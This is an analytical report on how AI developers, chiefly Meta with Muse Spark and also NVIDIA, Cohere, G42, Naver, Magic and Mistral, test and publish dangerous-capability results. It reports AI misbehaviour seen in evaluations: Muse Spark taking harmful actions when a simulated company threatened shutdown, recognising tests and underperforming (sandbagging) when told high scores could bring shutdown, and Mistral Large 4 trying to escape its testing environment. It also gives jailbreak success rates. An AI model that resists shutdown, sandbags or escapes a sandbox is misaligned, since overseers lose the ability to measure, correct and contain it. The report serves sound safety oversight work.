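Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. It offered the model only through its own assistant, Meta AI, and did not release the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives scores in all three risk areas of the new framework. It also includes Llama 4 Maverick as a comparison model, which provides capability results missing from the Llama 4 model card a year earlier.

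| Benchmark, % | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 26.1 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 44.9 | 55.7 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.2 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 48.0 |
| WMDP-Bio | 85.9 | 88.4 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| WMDP-Chem | 77.1 | 85.6 | 81.0 | 85.6 |
| ProtocolQA | 64.7 | 87.3 | 77.5 | 89.9 |

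Even Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly above the expert average of about 22% on the virology test, though Amazon's Nova Premier, released the same month, scored higher. The test was so new that Meta may not have had this score when it wrote the Llama 4 model card.

Meta thought these benchmarks were hard to interpret because it isn't clear what score would show that a model could help an attacker in practice. So it worked with Faculty, a British AI company, on 44 tasks based on obstacles a real attacker would face. The tasks cover making chemical agents, making and releasing biological agents, and operational matters such as planning and avoiding detection. Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training, and added a jailbreak because even that version refused some tasks. Another AI model graded the answers against experts' marking schemes. Meta called an answer "possibly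 enabling" if it earned at least 50% of the points and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70%.

| Tasks at least "possibly enabling" | Muse Spark | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Operations | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

These numbers are rough. The experts had also listed critical failures, meaning mistakes that would ruin an attempt, but they disagreed about how to define them, and Meta left them out of the published scores. An answer could therefore earn 70% and still contain one. The grading model was also the best open-weight model in the table, so it graded its own answers. However, Meta tested Muse Spark without tools or internet access and treats the scores as a lower bound. A separate group of experts read some of the answers and agreed that Muse Spark could make an attack easier.

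Based on this evidence, Meta rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, meaning it could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to a threat scenario. An open-weight model did about as well, but because of the new baseline, Meta didn't use that as a reason for a lower rating.

Meta's list of its chemical and biological tests includes no experiment with human participants. Meta ran one for the much weaker Llama 3, and repeating it would have been the most direct way to measure how much Muse Spark helps a novice. The omission would matter more if Meta had declared Muse Spark safe, but the company assumed the model was dangerous and moved on to safeguards.

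### After the safeguards

Meta's framework allowed a launch only if safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. Most of the published evidence that they did so consists of refusal rates:

| Share of dangerous requests refused | Meta AI | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER, 501 biosecurity prompts | 98.0% | 74.7% | 95.4% | 61.5% |
| Sensitive virology test questions | 86.7% | 8.6% | 47.6% | 2.2% |
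| Sensitive human pathogens questions | 94.3% | 9.8% | 73.6% | 4.0% |
| Meta's chemical weapons prompts | 99.4% | 88.4% | 97.6% | 96.6% |

Meta AI clearly refuses more than its rivals, though the comparison favours it. Meta tested its own finished product with all its filters, but tested the rivals through their developer interfaces, which may lack the protections of their consumer apps.

The weak point is resistance to jailbreaks. Meta tried five fixed attack techniques on the biosecurity prompts, and Meta AI refused between 92.6% and 99.2% of them. But a determined attacker changes tactics after each refusal, and Meta planned to investigate such adaptive attacks on these topics only later. In a broader test of harmful requests, adaptive attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. That test covered the model without Meta AI's extra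 filters, so the product was probably harder to break. Meta also monitors users for persistent misuse, but keeps the details secret to avoid helping people evade it.

The conclusion that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" is plausible for ordinary misuse. For a skilled and patient attacker, it depends on safeguards that readers can't assess. Meta added protections in response to a test result and documented that result, which few late adopters have done.

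### Hacking and loss of control

Meta rated the hacking risk moderate even before safeguards. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the Cybench challenges on the first attempt, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%. Irregular, a security company, tested the model with its own software and private challenges. Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 isolated tasks but none of 10 complete attacks, which each required moving through several machines. This result is directly relevant to Meta's threshold because Meta's scenarios involve complete attacks.

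Meta also took unusual care not to understate the model's ability. It let Muse Spark work on a challenge for up to 24 hours. Unlike Amazon, it ran its hacking tests without content filters, and the model rarely refused. Meta also ran Claude Opus 4.6 with the same test software on CyberGym, the benchmark of real software flaws, and got 72.2%, more than the 66.6% Anthropic had reported. The software is therefore unlikely to explain Muse Spark's lower score of 43.5%. Meta also checked every success for cheating.

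For loss of control, Meta asks whether a model could defeat the two checks that people rely on most, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. One way to defeat testing would be to speed up AI research so much that the testers can't keep pace. Here Meta published numerical reference points:

- On the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Muse Spark scored 42.9%, and Meta would become concerned at about 50%.
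- On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, it won medals in 15.8%, against a reference point of 60%.

Meta stresses that crossing one of these numbers wouldn't automatically change the rating. Still, by publishing them, Meta shows readers roughly how much room is left, which Amazon and Microsoft don't do.

In a test where a simulated company threatened the model's goals or planned to shut it down, Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, which fits the "moderate or lower" rating less well than the other results. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took harmful actions in this test. Meta considered the result acceptable because Muse Spark lacked the other abilities it would need to escape control and didn't yet have much autonomy in Meta AI.

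### Did the model recognise the tests?

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had seen. Apollo couldn't tell whether this changed the model's behaviour.

Meta investigated by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The model wrote that it suspected it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones. In a follow-up across 20 evaluations, Meta found that recognising a test affected the model's behaviour in three, and wrote that none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch.

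Meta then tried to provoke deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). It told the model that high scores in dangerous subjects could lead to restrictions or an immediate shutdown, but didn't ask it to do badly. Scores fell by about 4% on average, and the drop was statistically significant on two of six question sets, WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Chem. In the detailed section, Meta calls this "emerging evidence of self-directed sandbagging", while in the summary it reports insufficient evidence of spontaneous sandbagging. These statements can both be true because the model underperformed only under artificial pressure, but someone who read only the summary would miss the finding.

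The bigger limitation is that Meta looked for sandbagging only on chemical and biological questions. It had already rated the model high risk in those areas, so hidden ability there would have changed little. It would matter more in hacking and AI research, where Meta relied on low scores to justify a moderate rating. When Meta asked the model whether a task was a safety test, the model correctly identified 33% of the chemical and biological tasks, 36% of the hacking tasks and 66% of those on loss of control. The model's failures at multi-machine attacks still look like a real lack of ability, especially since Irregular kept those challenges private.

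### When the report appeared

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on launch day, announced the new framework and described the Muse Spark report as though it were already available. The report is dated 28 April, 20 days later. Meta may have published it late, or it may have revised a version it had already published.

The difference matters because the announcement left out the most important finding, that the model had reached the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were applied. Meta wrote that its tests showed strong safeguards and no dangerous level of autonomy. If the report came out on 28 April, Muse Spark was at level 1 for its first three weeks, and users had only the reassuring results.

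### Two more reports in three months

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 3 June, covers a version that coordinates several agents and uses more computing on each answer. Meta repeated the main biology and chemistry benchmarks, and most scores rose slightly. It left its ratings unchanged, both before and after safeguards. The refusal rate on BioTIER fell from 98.0% to 95.4%.

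Meta did not repeat the practical hacking tests for Contemplating. It assumed that Contemplating was no better than Muse Spark, partly because it expected little gain "for a given token budget", meaning the same amount of generated text. But Contemplating is designed to use a larger budget, and Meta had found in April that budget affected Cybench scores more than working time did. A stronger reason for skipping the tests is that Contemplating ran only as a chat service without the tools a hacker would need, which makes the omission defensible for that product.

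Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, accompanied a change that let outside developers connect the model to their own software. Meta also retested the model's hacking ability.

| Hacking test, first attempt | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 43.5% | 59.0% | 81.8% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 0% | 0.5% | 26.0% |
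| ExploitGym (writing working exploits) | Not reported | 0.8% | 14.8% |

This time Meta could not rule out high risk for hacking before safeguards, although the model's success rate at complete attacks was still only half a percent. Meta added safeguards for developers' use and again rated the remaining risk moderate or lower. The new pre-safeguard rating is good evidence that Meta applies its thresholds instead of copying the old conclusion. But three months earlier, in April, failure at complete attacks had been a main reason for the moderate rating, so readers can tell little from the published scores about where the threshold lies.

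Muse Spark 1.1 did much better on the behaviour that looked worst in April, taking harmful actions in 1.1% of the simulated shutdown and goal-conflict cases, down from 47.7%. Successful jailbreaks in the broader harmful-requests test fell to 0.5%, from 25.2% for the older model in the new report. Meta gave the older model's rate as 44.6% in its first report, so it must have changed the test or the scoring, and only figures from the same report are comparable.

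There may be a gap in biology. In April, Meta postponed fully assessing its most extreme biological outcome, experts developing new weapons, until a later deployment called for it. Meta also wrote that computational biology skills matter most when a model can use specialist tools, for example through a developer interface. Muse Spark 1.1 has such an interface, but in its summary of the biological risk, Meta confirms the high rating only for the two less extreme outcomes.

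### The delay that Zuckerberg described

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Such a delay would matter because it would mean that safety findings had slowed a late adopter in a competitive market.

The reports on Muse Spark, Contemplating and Muse Spark 1.1 don't confirm Zuckerberg's claim of a postponement. Each has a section on how Meta reached its launch decision, and none of those sections mentions a delay. Their silence is weak evidence against the claim, since Zuckerberg may have meant a later model, and a company explaining why it released a model has little reason to describe an earlier delay. The improvements in Muse Spark 1.1 are equally consistent with extra safety work and ordinary development.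 To support the claim, Meta would have to name the model, its original launch date and the finding that delayed it.

### What changed at Meta

| Model | Release or report date | Published by release day? | Reporting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Yes | 1 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Yes | 1 |
| Muse Spark | Released 8 April 2026 | Unclear, report dated 28 April | 3 |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Report dated 3 June 2026 | Unclear | 3, with hacking ability assumed |
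| Muse Spark 1.1 | Report dated 9 July 2026 | Unclear | 3 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Glimmer | 2026 | Not rated | Not rated |

The 2025 framework does not explain the rise well. It was in force when Meta released Llama 4, yet Meta published less about that model than about Llama 3. Meta still uses the framework's method of outcomes and threat scenarios, but the framework did not firmly commit Meta to publishing results.

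The 2026 framework contains that promise, and the Muse reports follow its list of contents closely. But Meta announced the framework on the day it launched Muse Spark, so the same people presumably prepared the promise and the first report together. The later reports are better evidence that the promise has some effect on Meta's reporting. By June, Meta already had its launch publicity, but it still documented a variant of an existing model.

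New leadership could explain the change in Meta's reporting, and the timing fits well. In 2025 Meta moved its most advanced AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang. Axios described Muse Spark as the first model under him, and the division's own safety teams wrote the Muse reports. The new framework also makes two named positions, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, responsible for risk ratings and reports, where the old one referred to "a leadership team". By 2026 Meta also faced legal duties to report, which would have pushed any leadership to do so.

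The move to a closed product probably made Meta more willing to publish bad news. A company that keeps the weights private can report a high-risk result, add filters and launch anyway. With open weights, users can remove the safeguards, so the same result could block the release under either framework. That gives an open-weight developer a reason to test less thoroughly. Meta did publish uplift studies for the open Llama 3, so closure can't be the whole explanation, but those studies had found nothing alarming.

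Muse Glimmer offers a way to tell these explanations apart. Meta released it with open weights in August 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and the menu on the developer site page Meta's *Llama 4* lists it alongside Muse Spark 1.2. The new framework applies to both open and closed frontier releases. For Muse Spark, Meta excluded attacks in which someone retrains the model to be harmful, reasoning that users had no access to the weights. If Glimmer counts as a frontier model, Meta is obliged to publish a report that includes those attacks.

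## NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic

Meta's 2026 framework requires a report for every frontier release, so a missing report would breach it. It is harder to say when NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic owe a report. If one of them publishes no capability tests, it may have released no new model, or only a model that it doesn't regard as frontier, for which its framework may not require tests. It may also have released a model that its framework covers and either skipped the tests or withheld the results. Only in that last case has the company fallen short of its own framework.

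Each framework has its own rule for when testing starts, and that rule determines which of these reasons the company can give. Frameworks alone can't show what a company reported about a particular model, so none of the five has a reporting level. But they do limit the level each company could reach, to level 2 for NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver, whose frameworks have no capability thresholds, and to level 3 for G42 and Magic.

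### NVIDIA's definition of a frontier model

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, also releases language models, including the Nemotron family. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), the version of its framework that applies from August 2025, states that "frontier AI models are not currently under development at NVIDIA". If a Nemotron model card from that period had no weapons or hacking tests, NVIDIA could cite this as the reason.

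The explanation depends on NVIDIA's narrow definition of a frontier model as a general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". The Seoul commitments use the phrase "match or exceed", whereas NVIDIA's definition excludes a model that only equals the best existing one. NVIDIA also can't know whether a model qualifies until it has trained the model and compared it with rival models.

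Under the framework, however, NVIDIA also gives each model a risk category from 1 to 5 at the design stage. The category is the highest of three scores, for what the model can do, where customers will use it and how independently it acts. On the capability scale, text generation scores 2, a wide variety of distinct capabilities scores 4, and a wide variety of undefined capabilities scores 5. A general-purpose language model seems to fit the last description, since nobody can list in advance everything users will ask of it. Yet Simkin and colleagues treat category 5 as the category for frontier models, which NVIDIA says it isn't developing.

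The category determines who has to approve the model. In categories 1 and 2, engineers only document their test results. In category 5, NVIDIA has to complete a detailed risk assessment and get approval from an independent committee, and it gives its own AI ethics committee as an example. NVIDIA could resolve the ambiguity by listing the category on each Nemotron card.

NVIDIA's framework names few capability tests. For dangerous knowledge, it names WMDP, the multiple-choice exam that Amazon and xAI also used. It suggests that MoleculeNet, a collection of chemistry data, could be repurposed to check whether a model can generate toxic compounds. For hacking, it names only MBPP, a test of ordinary programming that "would need adaptation to test for malicious code patterns". Before a release, NVIDIA gives top priority to Garak, an open-source scanner that it supports. Garak runs known attacks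 on language models, so it mainly measures how well a model withstands them rather than how much the model could help an attacker.

### How NVIDIA scores a hazard

NVIDIA's scoring method would make a threshold finding difficult even with better tests. Engineers give each hazard a score from 1 to 64, using this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

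Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. The other four factors each score 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher values for harm that lasts longer, starts faster, or is harder to detect or predict. The formula has no factor for the number of people harmed. Two invented hazards show what follows from this:

| | Help with a pathogen attack | Wrong delivery dates from a shop's chatbot |
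|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 | 4 |
| Duration + speed of onset | 2 + 2 | 1 + 1 |
| Detectability + predictability | 2 + 2 | 1 + 1 |
| Risk score | 16 | 16 |

The pathogen attack has the highest value on every factor except frequency. A hazard with a very low probability therefore cannot score above 16 out of 64, even if it would kill thousands of people. Microsoft and Amazon wrote their thresholds for rare, catastrophic events like this one.

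Simkin and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. They write that the exact score of a single risk provides little insight and that comparing models is more useful. They also promise to stress-test frontier models against "extreme but plausible scenarios". But NVIDIA says it isn't developing any frontier models, so the stress tests don't yet apply to any of its models.

NVIDIA's worked example gives disinformation a score of 49, which falls to 5 after NVIDIA blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds watermarks. The example should not be taken too literally, because the formula can't produce a score of 49. The nearest possible value is 48.

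NVIDIA promises to publish more than its testing plans would suggest. It says that "all relevant data from the risk evaluation process" will go into its model cards, and it doesn't limit this promise to frontier models. NVIDIA could therefore justify a Nemotron card without weapons tests by saying that the model isn't frontier, but it couldn't use that argument to justify a card with no risk data at all. The word "relevant" gives NVIDIA some discretion, since the company decides what customers need to know.

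NVIDIA's models are also harder to safeguard because the company offers many of them for download. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves fewer opportunities to reduce the risks. They plan to restrict the fine-tuning of frontier models in NeMo Customizer, NVIDIA's own service, but this wouldn't apply to downloaded copies.

### Cohere sets catastrophic risks aside

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, announced its framework on 11 February 2025 (Cohere, 2025), a day after the Paris summit opened, though the document may have been online a few days earlier. The company presented it as part of several industry commitments.

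Most other signatories set thresholds for capabilities such as help with weapons or autonomous research. Cohere (2025) describes this approach in its framework but declines to follow it, and instead bases its decisions on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It tests for harms such as discriminatory summaries of job applications, insecure code, and child sexual abuse material.

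Cohere argues that research on catastrophic risks is too immature to use. For example, it says that existing studies on biological weapons ignore the steps of an attack beyond access to information and don't systematically compare language models with other tools, such as the internet. The first objection has some force, because building a working weapon takes much more than a written plan. The second was already partly out of date, because Meta had made that comparison in its Llama 3 weapons study seven months earlier and found no significant uplift. Cohere could have cited that study as evidence that the risk was low, but the study also showed that a company can run such a test.

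Cohere evaluates each model throughout development and again before launch. Its "bright line" for release is that the new model shows "no significant regressions" from earlier versions in performance or security. This rule prevents a model from getting worse, but it doesn't set an absolute limit. If Cohere's old model could solve 2 of 40 hacking challenges and its new one could solve 20, while both refused the same share of harmful requests, the new model would pass because nothing had deteriorated. The jump in hacking skill would probably appear as an improvement in the coding scores.

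METR finds no conditions for halting development or deployment in Cohere's framework, the only one of the twelve with neither. This is slightly harsh, since Cohere promises to investigate and fix any regression before release, but that rule would not stop a launch at any level of dangerous capability.

Cohere's better argument is that its customers are businesses, which usually control how their employees use company software. It therefore rates the likelihood that someone will use its models to write malware as low, though it rates the severity as high to very high. It concedes that the same model would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

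The argument is weaker when Cohere can't see who is using the model. Some customers run its models on their own servers, where Cohere has no access to their data and leaves monitoring to them. By June 2026 Cohere was also using a banner on its author page *Joshua Aguiar* to advertise Command A+, which it called its "fastest, most powerful language model yet" and described as available open-source. People who download a model may not be employees supervised by their company, so the low likelihood that Cohere assigned to malware in 2025 can't be applied to Command A+ without a new assessment.

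Cohere promises to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and evaluation results, including results on BOLD, a benchmark of bias in generated text. It also mentions red-teaming based on realistic uses of the models, with outside organisations such as NIST, the US standards agency. None of this obliges Cohere to test its models for weapons capabilities. If the documents for Command A+ contained no such test, Cohere could say that its framework doesn't require one, without having to argue that the model was too weak to count as frontier. The omission would be consistent with the framework, but not with the Seoul promise to set thresholds for severe risks.

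### G42's shortcut

G42 published its framework on 5 February 2025, according to the *Publications* page on its website. The framework sets out a sequence for testing a model against its biological and hacking thresholds.

G42 first tests its model on benchmarks relevant to the dangerous capability. If the model scores lower than another organisation's model that testers have found to be "definitively below the capability threshold", G42 presumes that its own model is also below the threshold. If these tests can't rule out a dangerous level of skill, G42 runs deeper ones, using techniques such as fine-tuning the model and giving it software tools.

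G42's shortcut is more sensible than Microsoft's screening procedure because it uses tests related to the danger and compares the model with one that somebody has cleared. Microsoft compares a model's general abilities with those of the best existing models, whether or not those models are dangerous.

But the rule, as METR quotes it, doesn't specify who must have cleared the other model or how. Amazon, for example, cleared Nova Premier against a threshold that requires reliable production and deployment of a weapon, while G42's biological threshold mentions neither reliability nor deployment. A model weaker than Nova Premier could therefore be below Amazon's threshold but above G42's.

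The language of testing is another possible gap. G42 develops Jais, an Arabic language model, and a model trained mainly for Arabic may score lower on an English benchmark than on the same questions in Arabic. G42 writes only that such models "may be tested in those languages".

G42 could easily report its use of the shortcut. It could reach level 3 for a weak model by publishing the model's benchmark scores, naming the cleared model and stating that its own model is below both thresholds. It could also publish the safeguard level it assigned. G42 has four levels of deployment safeguards, from basic safeguards for minimal risks to "maximum safety protocols for high-stakes models", so readers would learn roughly how dangerous the company thought the model was.

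G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) contains no results for either threshold and doesn't identify any model as frontier. The company had promised a report with "key safety insights and risk assessments", and this was the first one. Its chapter on testing describes G42's risk assessment forms, the committees that read them and the importance of red-teaming.

G42 does report that 92% of its full-time employees have completed basic training on AI risks, and that one of its training programmes added 14 billion Arabic tokens to Jais. It also describes two public leaderboards, AraGen for Arabic text and MEDIC for clinical models. AraGen scores include honesty and harmlessness, and MEDIC covers clinical safety, but neither measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

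The report also contradicts G42's summary of the framework. According to the report, the framework has thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and "autonomous decision-making risks", but the summary lists autonomous operation only as a potential future addition. A reader of the report could easily conclude that G42 tests for autonomy risks too.

G42's results are probably missing because its models are behind the frontier. METR discusses G42 with companies that "have not yet trained and deployed frontier models", and Jais may well be far below both thresholds. That excuses G42 from the deeper tests, but it still has to run the benchmarks, because its rule for weaker models is a presumption based on benchmark scores.

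### The outside review that G42 promised

When G42 launched the framework, it said it would conduct internal governance audits and "engage in annual external reviews to ensure compliance". An outside review would be particularly useful because the board that oversees the framework consists of four G42 executives. The committee that G42 describes as an independent evaluation body is also internal.

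Eight months later, in the October 2025 report, G42 still described the review as a plan, writing that "we will conduct annual external governance audits". External auditing is one of 23 initiatives. G42 says many of them are under way and the rest are scheduled, but doesn't specify which group includes the audits. The report doesn't name an auditor or give a date.

This did not yet mean that G42 had missed a deadline. It planned to introduce the framework in three phases: governance structures in the first six months, red-teaming and monitoring in the next six, and external collaboration only after a year. An annual review would therefore be due around February 2026 at the earliest. That month, G42's publications page listed the framework, the transparency report and two articles about AI in the workplace, but no external review.

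There is therefore no public sign that G42 had the review done in the framework's first year. G42 promised to have reviews but didn't clearly promise to publish them, so it may have commissioned one privately. It said it would update its transparency report every year, and the 2026 edition would be the natural place to name the reviewer and summarise the findings. SaferAI and METR helped G42 develop the framework, but that work can't count as the review because there was not yet a framework to comply with.

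### Naver's calendar and Magic's coding score

Naver, the South Korean internet company behind the HyperCLOVA X language models, has the simplest rule of the five for when to test. According to METR, it aims to evaluate its AI systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold.

A sixfold increase is hard to apply to most test scores, because a model that answers 20% of questions correctly can't improve to 120%. Naver avoids this problem by suggesting the amount of computing as an indicator, since larger systems usually perform better. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework similarly uses a fourfold increase in "effective compute" as one trigger for a full assessment.

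The three-month interval, as METR quotes it, has an advantage over a rule based on the frontier because it applies whether or not Naver releases a new model, and however its models compare with rivals. A company that kept to it would have completed four rounds of tests in 2025. If Naver published no results from them, neither the lack of a new model nor the weakness of its existing ones would fully explain why.

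However, the interval is only a goal, and the passage sets it for loss of control but not for misuse, the framework's other risk area. Naver also may not have promised to publish the results, so it could run four rounds of tests a year without reporting any of them publicly. The accountability passages that METR quotes describe how a working group decides which risks to raise with the board, and how the board or its risk committee makes the final decision.

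Under its 2024 policy, Magic, which develops AI for programming, checks at the end of a training run whether the model scores more than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems. If it does, Magic has to design "a full system of dangerous capabilities evaluations" and add it to the policy, along with planned safeguards, before it develops the model much further or releases it. If the tests aren't ready by then, Magic has to halt development until they are.

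NVIDIA's definition sets a threshold that rises whenever a rival releases a better model, so the company may never reach it. Magic's threshold is a fixed score, which becomes easier to reach as coding models improve, and a model could eventually pass it while being far behind the leaders. For the public, Magic's problem is preferable because it leads to too many tests rather than too few. Under a second rule, Magic also evaluates any model that exceeds the current frontier in coding before releasing it.

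It isn't clear whether Magic has released a model. METR groups it with the companies that hadn't yet trained and deployed frontier models, but that group includes Microsoft, which had released MAI-1-preview by then. Magic may therefore have released a smaller model.

Magic's policy required the company to revise it if a model passed 50%, and METR's December 2025 list of frameworks shows no update for Magic. This is only weak evidence that no model passed 50%, because the list omits Meta's July revision, and Magic may have had such a model and left the policy unchanged.

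Outsiders might not learn of a high score at Magic. Its engineers have to report one immediately to the company's leadership and board, and the board receives the latest benchmark results every quarter, but the accountability passages in METR's comparison don't mention publishing the results. To reach level 3, Magic would have to tell the public more than those passages require.

### What could explain missing results

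| Company | What starts the tests | Promised reporting | Possible explanation for missing capability tests | Highest possible level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | A risk category for each model at the design stage; extra stress tests for frontier models | Relevant risk data in model cards | It says it has no frontier models in development | 2 |
| Cohere | Each model launch | Evaluation results, capabilities and limitations | Its framework doesn't ask for tests of catastrophic risks | 2 |
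| G42 | Benchmarks first; deeper tests if these can't rule out dangerous skill | Annual transparency report | Its models may be weaker than a cleared model, but it has to run the benchmarks to know | 3 |
| Naver | Every three months, or a sixfold rise in performance | Internal reports to the board; public reporting unclear | It may not have promised to publish the results | 2 |
| Magic | More than 50% on LiveCodeBench, or coding performance beyond the frontier | Quarterly reports to the board; public reporting unclear | It may not have released a model | 3 |

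## Signatories without a framework and developers that never signed

NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic have published frameworks that outsiders can hold them to. Eight other late adopters had published no framework for severe risks by December 2025, and some large developers never signed the Seoul commitments. If frameworks lead companies to report capability tests, companies without one should report fewer tests.

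### Who has published since the deadline

Between March and December 2025, only NVIDIA left METR's list of signatories without a framework, and six names remained. For two of the six, there is later evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no published framework at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and urged Mistral to publish a full one. The institute had recorded a framework at Z.ai in 2025 but now agrees with METR.

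| Company | Signed the commitments? | Framework for severe risks | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Yes | None | June 2026 |
| Z.ai | Yes | None | June 2026 |
| MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | None | December 2025 |
| IBM | Yes | Summary of existing governance practices | December 2025 |
| Samsung | Yes | Framework for on-device AI only | December 2025 |
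| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | None | June 2026 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No | Yes | July 2025 |

A summary like IBM's can explain who approves a model without specifying how dangerous a model must be for them to reject it. Samsung has a better excuse, since a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to be at the frontier. But a document about on-device AI doesn't cover any larger models Samsung might run on servers.

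### Mistral and the EU code

Mistral may have to write a framework for legal reasons. It signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to Europe Alternatives' directory page *Mistral AI*. The code's safety chapter covers frameworks, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu it applies only to models with "systemic risk". For now that means models above the EU's cut-off of 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company whose models all stay below the cut-off can sign the code without having to write a framework.

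On its legal pages, Mistral classifies Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, as a "General Purpose AI Model" and doesn't mention systemic risk. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral's documents don't make clear how the company classifies that model's successor, Mistral Large 4, which has about 52 billion active parameters. By the same calculation as for MAI-Thinking-1, Large 4 would reach the cut-off after training on about 32 trillion tokens, even without counting any reinforcement learning. Microsoft used slightly more tokens than that for MAI-Thinking-1.

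Large 4 could therefore easily exceed the threshold. If it does, the EU's concessions for freely licensed models don't apply, and Mistral needs a framework. It might still give that framework to regulators without publishing it.

### Hacking scores as a selling point

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4, nicknamed Le Chonk, on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that the company had planned to hold the weights back until security tests were complete. Security companies, trusted partners and state institutions tested a version with limited moderation and extended hacking abilities, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. Testing such a version was sounder than Amazon's approach, in which the company's filters interrupted its own hacking tests. A Mistral vice-president told Reuters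 that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that the company had expected this and prevented it, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*.

Mistral reported that Large 4 solved 93% of the Cybench challenges. On a test of reproducing and repairing real software flaws, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the model's preview version scored 82%, the highest of any model. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1%. Both declined some tasks, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability, but Large 4 also narrowly beat models that scored in the seventies. It scored much lower on the two other tests in the firm's Cyber Index, at 51% and 16%.

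Mistral published these capability results for Large 4 without a framework, and presented them as reasons to use the model, under the slogan "Trusted by Defenders". Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the same Cybench score, and Meta could not rule out that it posed a high hacking risk before safeguards. Meta based that rating on more than one benchmark, so the matching scores don't prove that Large 4 is equally dangerous. They do raise the question of whether its hacking risk is high, which a threshold would answer, but Mistral has not published one. Mistral also does not appear to have said what test result would have made it withhold the weights.

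According to news.at, Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly. Mistral says the model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests. The outside findings Mistral quotes are closer to customer endorsements than to risk assessments. For example, the consultancy Booz Allen praises the model's ability to detect vulnerabilities at an attractive cost.

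Large 4 gets reporting level 1, for hacking only. Mistral does not appear to have published results for biological or chemical weapons, though it already had a reason to run such tests. In May 2025, Euronews reported that an American AI security company had found two Mistral models that would discuss how to make the nerve agent VX last longer in the environment (Davies, 2025). That finding shows that the models failed to refuse, but it does not show whether the advice would have worked.

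### Mistral's case for leaving controls to customers

Mistral objects to how the Future of Life Institute assesses companies like Mistral. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it argues that enterprises decide how to fine-tune and deploy open-weight models and "can build in the specific safety controls their context requires". It adds that it is also risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models under independent scrutiny are a check on that power.

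The argument is strongest for hacking. A security team often has to prove that a flaw is real before repairing it, and a closed model may refuse to help. It is worse if the provider cuts off access in the middle of an attack. With open weights, the team can set its own rules. Mistral also supplies a small moderation model for this, called Shieldstral. Developers write a policy as a plain-language question, and the model answers yes or no for each output, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026).

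But this argument is about who should choose the safeguards, and a capability test measures what the model can do without them. Customers need that information to choose well. A pharmaceutical company that connects Large 4 to its laboratory software should know how well the model troubleshoots work with dangerous pathogens. Mistral could run the specialised tests once and publish the results for everyone, but without published results, each customer has to run the same tests or guess.

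The argument also assumes that whoever deploys the model wants controls, but an attacker can download the same weights and run them without any. Mistral warns that the protections on its own servers don't automatically carry over to self-hosted copies, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

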